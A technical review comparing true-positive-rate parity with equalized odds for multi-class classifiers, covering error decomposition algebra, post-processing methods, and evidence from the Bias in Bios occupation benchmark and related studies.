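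Sampling error also seems too small to explain some of the losses. In the Parkinson's data, the average true-positive rate fell from 89% on the fitting data to 78% on held-out data. The fitting data included about 4,700 people, or nearly 800 on average for each combination of group and class, so the typical error in a rate near 90% is about one percentage point. The 11-point drop is surprising because replacing labels with a fixed table doesn't magnify errors in a row of the confusion matrix. Some very small combinations or a problem in the procedure may have contributed. The experiment is a good reason to check any correction on held-out data, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how many people equalized odds requires.

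Boubekraoui and colleagues also got poor results from Putzel and Lee's method on seven multi-class datasets, three of which came from the same sources. Averaged over the datasets, the method gave a worse balance of fairness and predictive performance on held-out data than logistic regression with no correction.

### Why the saving in data may be small

Putzel and Lee did not repeat the cross-validation for TPR parity. There are good reasons to doubt that TPR parity needs K−1 times less data just because it has K−1 times fewer equations.

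TPR parity and equalized odds depend on data from the same people. Suppose a hospital has records of only 40 emergency patients in group 2. These patients determine both the true-positive rate for emergencies and how often the classifier sends emergencies to the routine or urgent queue. Equalized odds uses more numbers from this row of the confusion matrix, but it doesn't need a separate sample for each one. The small sample also limits TPR parity, since a true-positive rate of 0.80 estimated from 40 patients has a standard error of about 0.06.

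Xian and Zhao's bound on LinearPost's sampling error is the same for TPR parity and equalized odds. It depends on the numbers of people, classes and group-and-class combinations, and on the share of people in the rarest combination, all of which are the same for both criteria. The number of fairness constraints does not appear in the bound.

An upper bound can't show that the real errors are equal, though. Xian and Zhao derive theirs for a general family of rules with a weight for every combination of predicted class, group and true class. The rule for TPR parity needs only one multiplier per group and class, and simpler rules usually overfit less. A sharper analysis might therefore favour TPR parity.

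The conclusion is similar for the label-replacement method. Putzel and Lee argue that it becomes unreliable when there are few people for each replacement probability it has to learn. The obesity data have two groups and five classes, which makes 50 probabilities under either criterion. TPR parity imposes 5 fairness equations and equalized odds 20, and both need ten more to make each row of the tables sum to 1. Since a linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than equations, TPR parity needs at most 15 non-zero probabilities and equalized odds at most 30. TPR parity can therefore use simpler tables, which should help somewhat on new data, but much less than the ratio of 5 to 20 fairness equations would suggest.

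### Accuracy in principle

TPR parity is a weaker criterion than equalized odds, so at the same tolerance, the lowest achievable loss under TPR parity is no higher than under equalized odds. This guarantee applies only to the loss being minimised, so if a developer minimises a weighted loss, plain accuracy could still be lower under TPR parity. The guarantee also doesn't extend to measured results on new data, where overfitting and imperfect training can reverse the order.

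The triage classifier from the first example shows how large the difference in accuracy can be. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and have the case mixes given earlier. The classifier's overall accuracy is then 78%, and enforcing TPR parity doesn't lower it because the classifier already satisfies that criterion. If the hospital instead enforces exact equalized odds by replacing labels, the most accurate solution of the linear program reaches only about 71%.

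That solution changes 30% of group 1's urgent labels to routine and 32% of group 2's urgent labels to emergency, and makes some smaller changes. The program evens out the classifier's mistakes on urgent patients by adding errors in the opposite direction in each group. The true-positive rate for urgent patients falls from 0.60 to 0.42 in both groups. A method that uses class probabilities could probably do better.

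The triage example is extreme because all the unfairness is in the kinds of error the classifier makes. When groups differ mainly in their true-positive rates, the two criteria require similar corrections, so TPR parity has less of an advantage over equalized odds.

The comparison also depends on whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. LinearPost limits the absolute difference between rates, whereas Alghamdi and colleagues limit the relative difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. With a relative tolerance of 10%, a true-positive rate of 0.80 may vary from 0.72 to 0.88, but an error rate of 0.02 may vary only from 0.018 to 0.022. A relative tolerance therefore makes equalized odds much more demanding for rare errors, while an absolute tolerance of 0.05 would barely constrain them.

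### Measured losses in accuracy

Putzel and Lee come closest to a direct comparison in their three-class simulations, which also showed how often a correction drops a class. They varied the number and size of the groups, the class balance and the original classifier's bias across 117 datasets, then used linear regression to estimate how these factors, the fairness criterion and the loss function affected accuracy.

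| Criterion | Effect on accuracy, 3 groups | Effect on accuracy, 2 groups | Effect on average TPR, 3 groups | Effect on average TPR, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classwise equality of odds (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPR parity | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Full equalized odds | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The effects are relative to the classwise criterion, so a value of 0.08 means that the correction preserved 8% more of the original accuracy than the classwise one did. TPR parity and full equalized odds had almost the same effect, but because the classwise reference is labeled "Equalized Odds", a reader could easily conclude that TPR parity preserves 8% more accuracy than full equalized odds. The confidence intervals extend about 0.03 to 0.05 either side of the accuracy estimates, so it is still possible that TPR parity preserves a few percent more.

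The results for the classwise criterion look wrong. Putzel and Lee gave all groups the same class balance, so the criterion should be no stricter than full equalized odds, at least with the slides' formula for the false detection rate. It should therefore increase the loss being minimised by no more than full equalized odds does, yet it appears to lose 8% more accuracy with three groups. Chance differences in class balance between small groups could explain some of this, as could the different formula in the main text or an error in the software. The comparison between TPR parity and full equalized odds doesn't depend on the reference criterion, because changing it would shift both effects equally. But a software error may affect them too.

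The choice between TPR parity and equalized odds affected accuracy much less than the quality of the original classifier did. When the classifier's predictions for a group were close to chance, the correction preserved 15% to 20% less of the original accuracy than when its bias was mild.

Other experiments measure only the performance lost under equalized odds. That loss is roughly the most that TPR parity could avoid, unless TPR parity makes the classifier better than it was originally. On Putzel and Lee's four real datasets, with fitting and testing on the same people, full equalized odds lowered the average true-positive rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. Their program maximised a weighted version of this rate, so TPR parity could have avoided a loss of roughly that size at most.

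Boubekraoui and colleagues found an even smaller drop in performance when they enforced equalized odds during training. Averaged over seven multi-class datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same as for ordinary logistic regression. Performance fell noticeably only on the two datasets with the most classes. Their method allows some disparity, so exact equalized odds might have lowered performance more.

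The tradeoff can worsen quickly as the number of classes and groups increases. Zhang and colleagues built three classification tasks from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and enforced equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.05. The ranges cover their training and post-processing methods.

| Groups | Classes | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy under equalized odds | Gap without correction | Gap under equalized odds |
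|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 63.5% | 58.5–60.9% | 0.44 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 8 | 16 | 56.3% | 46.4–48.9% | 0.71 | 0.26–0.35 |

With four classes, TPR parity could have reduced the loss by little more than half a percentage point. With 16 classes, equalized odds led to a loss of 7 to 10 points and the gap was still at least five times the tolerance, so TPR parity had much more room to reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test with TPR parity. They also increased the numbers of groups and classes together, and more groups make both criteria harder to satisfy.

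Xian and Zhao, and Zhang and colleagues, each enforced both criteria on the same datasets, but they report accuracy only as curves, with no table comparing the criteria at equal tolerance. The curves are hard to compare because each criterion has its own measure of unfairness. For Bias in Bios, Xian and Zhao use the root mean square of the gaps, over 28 entries for TPR parity and over 784 for equalized odds. If every true-positive rate differs by 0.10 between the genders, and the matching differences in errors are spread evenly over the other occupations, the same classifier scores 0.10 on the first measure and about 0.02 on the second. Points at the same horizontal position on the two criteria's curves can therefore represent very different amounts of unfairness. A fair comparison would apply each correction to the same model, at the same tolerance per entry, and report the accuracy of both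 results on held-out data.

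## When do TPR gaps make up most of the violation?

TPR parity removes only the differences between groups in how often a classifier recognises each class, so it is a close substitute for equalized odds when those differences make up most of the violation. Whether they do depends on how often the classifier is wrong, which wrong classes it predicts and how the auditor adds up the differences. Much of the answer follows from elementary algebra, but there is little published data on the rest.

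### Splitting the gap in one row

Take one true class y and two groups. For each predicted class k, let δ_k be group 1's entry in that row of the confusion matrix minus group 2's. Both rows sum to 1, so the differences sum to zero, and the TPR gap is

δ_y = −Σ δ_k, summing over all k ≠ y.

The TPR gap is therefore the net difference between the groups across all errors. If group 1 has more of one error and group 2 has more of another, the two differences partly cancel, and the TPR gap measures only the remainder.

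To see how much cancels, let P be the sum of the positive differences among the errors, and N the sum of the negative ones with the minus signs dropped. The size of the TPR gap is |P − N|. The row gap, which is half the sum of all the absolute differences in the row, is ½(|P − N| + P + N). This equals the larger of P and N, so

row gap = |TPR gap| + remainder,

where the remainder is the smaller of P and N.

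Suppose a triage classifier rates 10% of group 1's urgent patients as routine, 60% as urgent and 30% as emergencies. For group 2, the figures are 30%, 50% and 20%. Group 1's rate is 0.20 lower for the routine error and 0.10 higher for the emergency error, so N = 0.20 and P = 0.10. The TPR gap is 0.10, the row gap is 0.20 and the remainder is 0.10. To give group 2 the same row as group 1, the hospital would have to change the predictions for 20% of group 2's urgent patients from routine, half to urgent and half to emergency. Only the changes to urgent affect the true-positive rate.

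With more than two groups, the same split applies to each pair.

### How large the remainder can be

Each term in P is at most group 1's rate of that error, so P cannot exceed group 1's total error rate for the class. Likewise, N cannot exceed group 2's. The remainder is the smaller of P and N, so it is at most the smaller of the two groups' total error rates.

The remainder reaches this limit only if the two groups' errors never go to the same wrong class. In general, it equals the smaller error rate minus the overlap, which is the sum of the lower of the two groups' rates for each wrong class. In the triage example, the error rates are 0.40 and 0.50 and the overlap is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the remainder is again 0.10.

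TPR parity is a close substitute for equalized odds when errors are rare. If a classifier recognises 98% of a class in each group, the part of the violation that TPR parity misses is at most 0.02 for that class. That part can still be the whole violation, as it is when both groups have a true-positive rate of exactly 98% but their errors go to different classes.

The TPR gap can make up a large share of the row gap only if the groups' error rates differ. If group 1's error rate e₁ is higher than group 2's error rate e₂, the TPR gap is e₁ − e₂ and the rest of the row gap is at most e₂. The TPR gap therefore makes up at least 1 − e₂/e₁ of the row gap. If the classifier is wrong at least twice as often for one group as for the other, this share is at least half, regardless of which incorrect classes it predicts. With true-positive rates of 0.95 and 0.85, the share is at least two thirds. With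 0.85 and 0.75, the minimum is 40%, although the actual share can still be 100%.

### "Most" depends on the measure

The row gap is one of several ways to add up the differences. For a classifier with 28 classes, the table shows how much of one row's violation comes from the TPR gap under four measures.

| Measure | Extra errors spread evenly over the wrong classes | All extra errors go to one wrong class | Equal TPRs, different errors |
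|---|---|---|---|
| Row gap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of absolute differences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sum of squared differences | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| Largest single difference | The TPR gap | A tie between the TPR gap and one error | An error |

The TPR gap is at most half of the sum of absolute differences, because the total error rates must differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sum therefore counts the same difference twice, once as fewer correct predictions and once as more wrong ones. The row gap is half the sum, which corrects for the double counting.

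Squaring the differences favours the TPR gap when the errors scatter. If the TPR gap is d, the differences in the errors sum to −d, and their squares have the smallest total when all K−1 of them are equal. That total is d²/(K−1), so the TPR gap's share is at most

d² / (d² + d²/(K−1)) = (K−1)/K.

With 28 classes, the TPR gap can account for at most 27/28, or 96%, of the squared differences. If the extra errors spread evenly over only m wrong classes, its share is m/(m+1), which is 83% for five wrong classes and 50% for one. With only two classes in total, the share is always 50%, even though the TPR gap determines the whole row. TPR parity can therefore capture the whole violation even when the TPR gap's share is only 50%.

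When the remainder is zero, all error rates that differ between groups do so in the same direction, so none can differ by more than the TPR gap. Otherwise, an error rate can differ by more than the TPR gap, but the excess is at most the remainder. A classifier that satisfies TPR parity within Xian and Zhao's tolerance α therefore satisfies equalized odds within α plus its largest remainder.

The answer changes when rates are compared by ratio. Suppose one group has a true-positive rate of 0.85 and another 0.75, and errors are spread across the wrong classes in the same proportions in both groups. The true-positive rates differ by a factor of 1.13, while every error rate differs by a factor of 1.67. An auditor comparing ratios would find the largest violations off the diagonal, even though all of them come from the TPR gap. Sabato and colleagues also warn that ratios have no upper limit when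 some rates are close to zero, as they often are when there are many classes.

### How averages hide a TPR gap

If the true-positive rates in all 28 classes differ by 0.10 and the extra errors spread evenly, the TPR gaps make up 96% of the squared differences. Each of the 756 off-diagonal entries differs by only 0.10/27, or about 0.0037. Including these entries lowers the root mean square of the differences from 0.10 over the diagonal to about 0.02 over the full matrix, even though they add little to the squared differences.

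A threshold on such an average can therefore allow large TPR gaps. If an auditor accepts a root mean square of up to 0.05 over all entries, the classifier could pass with a TPR gap of 0.26 in every class.

Averages also make it hard to compare tasks with different numbers of classes. The mean absolute difference over all K² entries equals the average row gap multiplied by 2/K. In the experiments by Putzel and Lee described earlier, the mean absolute difference before correction was 0.07 for the cannabis data, with three classes, and 0.05 for the obesity data, with five. The average row gaps were therefore about 0.105 and 0.125, so the obesity classifier treated the groups more differently despite its lower mean absolute difference.

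### When the errors go to the same places

TPR gaps are most likely to dominate the violation when the classifier is accurate and each group's errors are spread over the same wrong classes in similar proportions. The group with the lower TPR then makes every type of error more often, and the rest of the violation is small.

Sabato and colleagues provide some evidence that TPR gaps make up more of the violation when classifiers are more accurate. They measure unfairness as the smallest share of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, which is a single confusion matrix for all groups, chosen to minimize this share. They calculate a lower bound from only one entry per row, whichever gives the highest value, and an upper bound from the whole matrix. In one experiment, they trained classifiers with three to nine classes on US census data and compared people who worked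 in different states. For the eight classifiers with error rates below 5%, the one-entry bound was at least 99% of the upper bound. For the 24 less accurate ones, it ranged from 39% to 94%. The true unfairness lies between the bounds, so one entry per row accounts for at least these percentages of it.

For four of the accurate classifiers, the true-positive rates capture all of the unfairness, even though the chosen entry need not be a true-positive rate. Their unfairness equals their error rate to the published precision, at 0.77%, 1.63%, 1.94% and 3.32%. An error-free baseline is then as good as any other, and each error counts as one departure from it, whichever wrong class it goes to. The lower bound also equals the error rate. A single off-diagonal entry could give that value only if all the errors in its row went to one class, and the true-positive rate would then contain the same information.

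High error rates don't always leave a large remainder. Sabato and colleagues also trained a decision tree to predict which of five types of labour a woman would have, and it was wrong 30.8% of the time. One entry per row still accounted for at least 92% of the unfairness between types of insurance and at least 58% of the unfairness between mothers of different races. The limit on the remainder covers the case where the groups' errors have nothing in common, which is probably rare.

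Grazioso and colleagues divided people in a census dataset into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. Averaged over ten test sets, the largest difference between men and women in any entry of the confusion matrix was 0.3342. A one-vs-rest check of the class with low income and more education, which compares only its true-positive rate and its one-vs-rest false-positive rate, also gave 0.3342. The false-positive rate mixes entries from two rows, so it would match a single entry only by coincidence. The largest difference is therefore almost certainly that class's TPR gap.

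With three classes, if neither error gap is larger than the TPR gap, the two errors must differ in the same direction. If they differed in opposite directions, one of them would have to differ by more than the TPR gap. The remainder is therefore zero, and the TPR gap is the whole row gap. In squared differences, the TPR gap's share is between one half and two thirds.

The results are less informative for their other dataset, which labels students as dropping out, still enrolled or graduating. The largest difference between men and women averaged 0.149, while the one-vs-rest checks gave averages of at most 0.117. The largest difference may have been in the rate of one type of error, but the averages would also differ this way if the class with the largest TPR gap varied between test sets.

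### Similar classes and group-specific errors

The TPR gap is less likely to make up most of the violation when a class is easily confused with several others and the groups' errors tend to fall in different ones, as with the urgent patients in the first triage example. This is less of a problem for classes at the end of a scale, since most of their errors can go in only one direction.

Programs that label sleep stages show this pattern. The usual stages are wakefulness, REM sleep and three increasingly deep stages of non-REM sleep, called N1, N2 and N3. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, the program mislabelled 14.6% of N3, almost all of it as N2. *CSPT-SleepNet* also reports that N3 errors went mostly to N2, whereas N1 errors went to wakefulness, N2 and REM. If every group's N3 errors go to N2, the N3 row works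 almost like a row with two classes, so the TPR gap makes up nearly the whole row gap but only about half of the squared differences. The remainder can be much larger in the N1 row because its errors are spread over three stages.

Some errors also depend on the group. *Assessing Gender Bias in Predictive Algorithms using eXplainable AI* (2022) describes a network that identifies emotions from facial photographs. It often mistook women's fear for happiness, but it confused men's fear with anger, happiness and sadness. It also very rarely recognized fear in women, so the remainder could be large. Recognizing fear at the same rate in women and men would not make the network confuse it with the same emotions in both groups.

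### Shares from a published confusion matrix

*YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep* compares the labels of an automated program, YASA, with those of human scorers. Its full counts for 483 nights, including 75 baseline nights, are enough to calculate the split exactly. Subtracting the baseline counts leaves 408 nights of normal or restricted sleep. The arithmetic is the same for these groups of nights as for groups of people defined by a protected attribute. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

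| True stage | TPR, baseline nights | TPR, other nights | TPR gap | Remainder | TPR gap's share of row gap | TPR gap's share of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 84.0% | 79.5% | 4.5 | 0.6 | 89% | 62% |
| N1 | 49.7% | 38.5% | 11.2 | 4.7 | 70% | 47% |
| N2 | 84.7% | 85.3% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 33% | 10% |
| N3 | 88.8% | 86.3% | 2.4 | <0.1 | 98% | 62% |
| REM | 87.6% | 79.4% | 8.2 | 0 | 100% | 54% |

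Summed over the five rows, TPR gaps account for 81% of the row gaps but only 51% of the squared differences. The REM row shows why. The program missed REM sleep more often on the other nights, and it labeled over 90% of the extra misses as N2. TPR parity would detect this disparity in full, but squared differences make nearly half of it appear to lie outside the TPR gap.

In the N2 row, the true-positive rates are almost equal, but the program mislabelled 4.0% of N2 as N1 on baseline nights and 2.4% on the other nights. That difference is nearly three times the TPR gap. It is still small, and it may be due to chance, since a few unusual sleepers could affect thousands of labels.

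Every remainder is far below its theoretical limit. In the N1 row, for example, the smaller error rate is 50%, so the remainder could have been as high as 50 points, but it was 4.7. The program made more errors on some nights than on others, but it mostly chose the same wrong stages.

The claim that TPR gaps make up most of the violation is largely untested in settings with demographic groups and many classes. *Responsible AI* (2021), on emotion recognition, and *Estimating sex and age for forensic applications using machine learning* (2019) both show separate confusion matrices for women and men, but as figures. A reliable calculation would need the underlying counts.

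Such a test would also need many people, because random variation inflates the measured remainder. Suppose a classifier with 28 classes treats two groups identically, recognising 80% of one class and spreading its errors evenly over the others. With 100 members of that class from each group, the measured TPR gap would average about 0.05 and the measured remainder about 0.10. An auditor could easily conclude that most of the violation comes from differences in the kinds of error, even though there is no violation.

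## What has the 28-occupation benchmark shown?

Much of the evidence on TPR gaps between demographic groups comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset for predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) created it to study online recruiting. If recruiting software fails to recognise that a woman is a surgeon, a hospital looking for surgeons may never see her name.

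### Collecting the biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. The number per occupation ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors.

The occupation label comes from the first sentence of each biography, so the classifier sees only the rest of the text. Most biographies refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and these pronouns provide a binary gender label.

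De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three models. The simplest, a "bag-of-words" model, is a logistic regression that uses only which words occur in the text. The second is also a logistic regression, but it uses the average of the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The third is a neural network that processes the words in order. They trained each model on 65% of the biographies and tested it on 25%, once with the full text and once without first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs".

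### Gaps that follow the gender balance

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the men's true-positive rate from the women's. The bag-of-words model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. The gaps correlated strongly with the share of women in each occupation, and the models tended to recognise people of an occupation's majority gender more often.

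| Model | Correlation between TPR gap and share of women, full text | Correlation without gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Removing the obvious gender words narrowed the gaps and hardly changed accuracy, but some large gaps remained. The rest of the text still contains information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier guessed a person's gender correctly from the remaining words 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, depending on the model. The neural network also gave more weight to words such as "women" and "husband" when the obvious ones were removed.

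In another test, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first names and swapped the gender words, so that "she" became "he" and so on. This changed 5.5% of the bag-of-words model's predictions, 12.2% of the embedding model's and 4.6% of the neural network's. For the bag-of-words model, they also listed the pairs of occupations that the swap affected most:

- For 14.7% of female rappers, it changed the prediction from model to rapper.
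- For 8.5% of female pastors, it changed the prediction from teacher to pastor.
- For 7.1% of male paralegals, it changed the prediction from attorney to paralegal.

These percentages are more likely to be shares of all the men or women in the occupation, as in the list above, than shares of the biographies that the swap corrected, as the paper defines them. Under the paper's definition, the shares for each occupation would sum to 100% over the 27 wrong occupations, so the largest would be at least 3.7%. The largest published figure for male yoga teachers is 3.3%.

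### How a gap compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose TPR gaps because they determine how a classifier changes the gender balance among the people it correctly recognises. If women make up a share π of an occupation, their share of the correct predictions is

π × (women's TPR) / (TPR for everyone in the occupation).

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the bag-of-words model classified correctly. The smaller group's share shrinks in this way whenever its true-positive rate is lower than the larger group's, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call compounding the imbalance.

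The effect grows when the classifier is used repeatedly. If only the people it recognises in one round enter the next, and the two rates for surgeons stay constant, women's share falls to about 9% after two rounds and 1% after ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the gap itself changed with women's share. These calculations illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts of the labour market, because in them nobody new enters the occupation and everyone the classifier misses leaves it.

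The moral argument draws on the idea of "compounding injustice" from political philosophy. On this view, people have a duty not to harm others through actions that are informed by earlier injustices against them and make those injustices worse. The argument therefore applies to occupations whose gender imbalance comes from past discrimination.

TPR parity prevents this kind of compounding because it makes women's share of the correct predictions equal to their share of the occupation. However, a recruiter who searches for surgeons also sees people whom the classifier has mistaken for surgeons, so the gender balance of the full list also depends on the off-diagonal entries of the confusion matrix.

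### From 28 gaps to one number

Comparing two methods is hard when each has 28 gaps, so Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combined each method's gaps into a root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared gap. They preferred this to a plain average because squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce. They also reported the largest gap.

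Romanov and colleagues used the measure to test a training method that discourages a link between people's names and the predicted probability of their true occupation. The method needs names only during training. They found it reduced gender and race gaps with almost no loss in the overall true-positive rate.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used the same measure. Its method trains a simple classifier to predict gender from a model's internal representation of a biography, then removes the direction the classifier relies on. It repeats this with new classifiers, up to 300 times in the paper's experiments. Each round trains on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, so the method removes differences between men and women in the same occupation, which are the ones that matter for TPR parity.

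| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For the language model BERT and the word embeddings, the method roughly halved the RMS gap and lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. It also weakened the correlation between each occupation's gap and its gender balance. For word embeddings, that correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43, well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues got by deleting gender words.

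Later researchers could plot their methods on the same axes, using one number for accuracy and one for unfairness. Xian and Zhao did this for LinearPost in 2024, fine-tuning BERT on the biographies from Ravfogel and colleagues' online copy of the dataset. Across their datasets, and especially on the multi-class ones, LinearPost usually gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the post-processing methods. Training-time methods could be more accurate but usually left larger fairness gaps.

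These results are more informative about TPR parity than about equalized odds. Adversarial training was LinearPost's only competitor for equalized odds on Bias in Bios, because FairProjection ran out of memory and two other methods were limited to two classes.

### Language models and two kinds of gap

In more recent studies, language models are asked to name the occupation. In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, on a reduced version of the dataset. Their method, BBA, identifies the inputs to a model's last layer that contribute most to differences in its output between groups, and fixes them at a constant value. They compared it with several earlier methods, including DDP, which changes only the prompt. The figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

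| Model | Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 72.4 | 6.05 | 28.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | BBA | 71.2 | 1.39 | 6.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 71.5 | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Llama 3.2 | DDP | 54.9 | 1.20 | 29.08 |
| Llama 3.2 | BBA | 75.0 | 1.02 | 10.48 |

The unmodified Llama 3.1 has a TPR gap of only 6 points but an RMS gap of nearly 29, most likely because the TPR gap is an average across occupations, in which gaps with opposite signs cancel. For example, if the TPR were 34 points higher for women than for men in half the occupations and 22 points lower in the other half, the average gap would be 6 points and the RMS gap 28.6.

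Lin and colleagues don't say how they combine the occupations, but other readings fit the numbers poorly. The 6.05 figure is not the difference in overall accuracy between women and men, which is 7.23. It also can't be a plain average of the absolute gaps. If the gaps in 28 occupations averaged 6.05, the RMS gap would be highest with one gap of 100 points, another of 69 and none in the rest, and even then it would be only 23.

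Small samples can also inflate an RMS gap, because squared random differences don't cancel. With only five men and five women in each occupation, chance alone would produce an RMS gap of about 28 points. Chance is probably not the main explanation here, since BBA reduced the gap to 6.5 points in the same test.

Whether DDP appears to make Llama 3.2 fairer depends on the measure used. DDP cut the TPR gap by almost three quarters, but the RMS gap rose and accuracy fell by more than 16 points. The TPR gap shrank because the gaps in favour of men and women offset each other more, not because the typical occupation was closer to parity.

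### Following a model trained on its own text

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used the benchmark to study what happens when a language model is trained on text written by language models. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with about the same number for each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies, which became training data for the next round. In the "recursive" version, each round continued training the latest model. In the "iterative" version, each round restarted from an earlier model and used only the newly written text.

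The models were tested on human-written biographies, but the task was much easier than choosing among 28 occupations. The model chose between the correct occupation and a fixed alternative, such as pastor or teacher. The main text describes the summary measure as an average of squared gaps, but the published numbers are root mean squares, the measure given in the appendix.

| Training data after the human-written biographies | RMS gap at the start | After round 1 | After round 5 |
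|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, model continues human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, model writes from three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Iterative, model continues human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, model writes from three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before the model's general abilities do. The first round supports this, since the RMS gap rose in all four versions while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. The later rounds are harder to interpret. In the first version in the table, the MMLU score had dropped from 42% to 32% by round 5. In the second, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the RMS gap returned almost to its starting value.

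The gaps for single occupations also fluctuate from round to round. In the first version, the gap for the occupation "model" went from 21 points in favour of women in round 4 to 24 points in favour of men in round 5. Attorneys and nurses alone account for about two thirds of the net rise in the squared gaps over the five rounds. The rise is therefore not steady across all 28 occupations.

The starting model also shows how gaps can cancel out when averaged. Its 28 signed gaps average only 2 points, while its RMS gap is 13.2. Five occupations (pastor, interior designer, professor, paralegal and attorney) account for more than 85% of the sum of the squared gaps. The model's true-positive rate was 44 points higher for male pastors than for female ones, and 30 points higher for female interior designers than for male ones.

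Because each question has only one wrong answer, these TPR gaps also show which mistakes the model made. It misclassified pastors as teachers more often when they were women, and interior designers as architects and paralegals as attorneys more often when they were men. Seven years earlier, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a very different model by swapping gender words and found the same three pairs. But the two-option task can't show how often such mistakes would occur if the model chose among all 28 occupations. Like any two-class task, it also can't distinguish TPR parity from equalized odds.

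### Limits of the data

The benchmark's gender and occupation labels are rough. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary gender label leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Each person also gets only one occupation label. If someone labeled a surgeon also teaches at a university, a prediction of "professor" counts as an error even though it is true.

Some combinations of gender and occupation are also very small. The original test set contains a quarter of the 1,406 rappers, or about 350 people. By Proskurina and colleagues' figures, about 10% of rappers in the data are women, so the test set has roughly 34 female rappers, and the 14.7% whose predictions changed from "model" to "rapper" are about five people. If the true-positive rate for these women is near 70%, its standard error is about 8 percentage points. The RMS gap gives rappers the same weight as professors,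 so the small number of rappers does not reduce the effect of this noise.

These studies report very little about which wrong occupations the models predicted, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence for comparing TPR parity with equalized odds. De-Arteaga and colleagues list a few pairs, Proskurina and colleagues allow only one wrong answer, and Xian and Zhao reduce all 784 entries to a single number. These results are not enough to calculate the remainder, the part of the disparity that TPR parity misses.

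## What goes unseen when the kinds of error are ignored?

Suppose a recruiting classifier correctly identifies 80% of male surgeons and 80% of female surgeons, and labels the rest as physicians or nurses. It labels most of the misclassified men as physicians and most of the misclassified women as nurses.

| | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Predicted nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
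| Female surgeons | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The TPR gap is 0, so the classifier satisfies TPR parity for surgeons. The row gap is 0.16, and all of it is remainder.

Misclassifying a surgeon as a physician may do little harm, because a recruiter looking for doctors will still see the profile. Misclassifying a surgeon as a nurse is worse. If the first error does 1 unit of harm and the second does 4, the expected harm is 0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.26 for a male surgeon and 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 0.74 for a female one. If both genders' errors were split evenly between the two occupations, the average error would do 2.5 units of harm, and a TPR gap of about 19 percentage points would be needed to produce the same difference of 0.48.

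### A bound on the difference in cost

Take one true class y, and let c_k be the cost to a member of y of being placed in class k. A correct prediction costs nothing. The expected cost for group a is the sum of W^a[y,k] · c_k over all wrong classes k, so the difference between two groups is

Σ δ_k · c_k, summing over all k ≠ y,

where δ_k is again group 1's rate of that error minus group 2's. Under TPR parity the δ_k sum to zero, so the positive differences and the negative ones have the same total size, which is the remainder R. The positive differences add at most R · c_max to group 1's relative cost, and the negative ones subtract at least R · c_min. Therefore

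difference in expected cost ≤ R · (c_max − c_min),

and the same holds with the groups swapped. In the surgeon example, the bound is 0.16 × 3 = 0.48, which is exactly the difference between 0.74 and 0.26. The costs reach the bound when one group's extra errors are all of the most expensive kind and the other group's are all of the cheapest.

If all errors for a class are equally harmful, the range of harm is zero and TPR parity equalises the expected harm for that class. The harm may still vary between true classes. Missing an emergency can be a hundred times worse than missing a routine case, as long as every wrong queue is equally bad for the emergency patient. With only two classes, each class has a single possible error, so the range is always zero.

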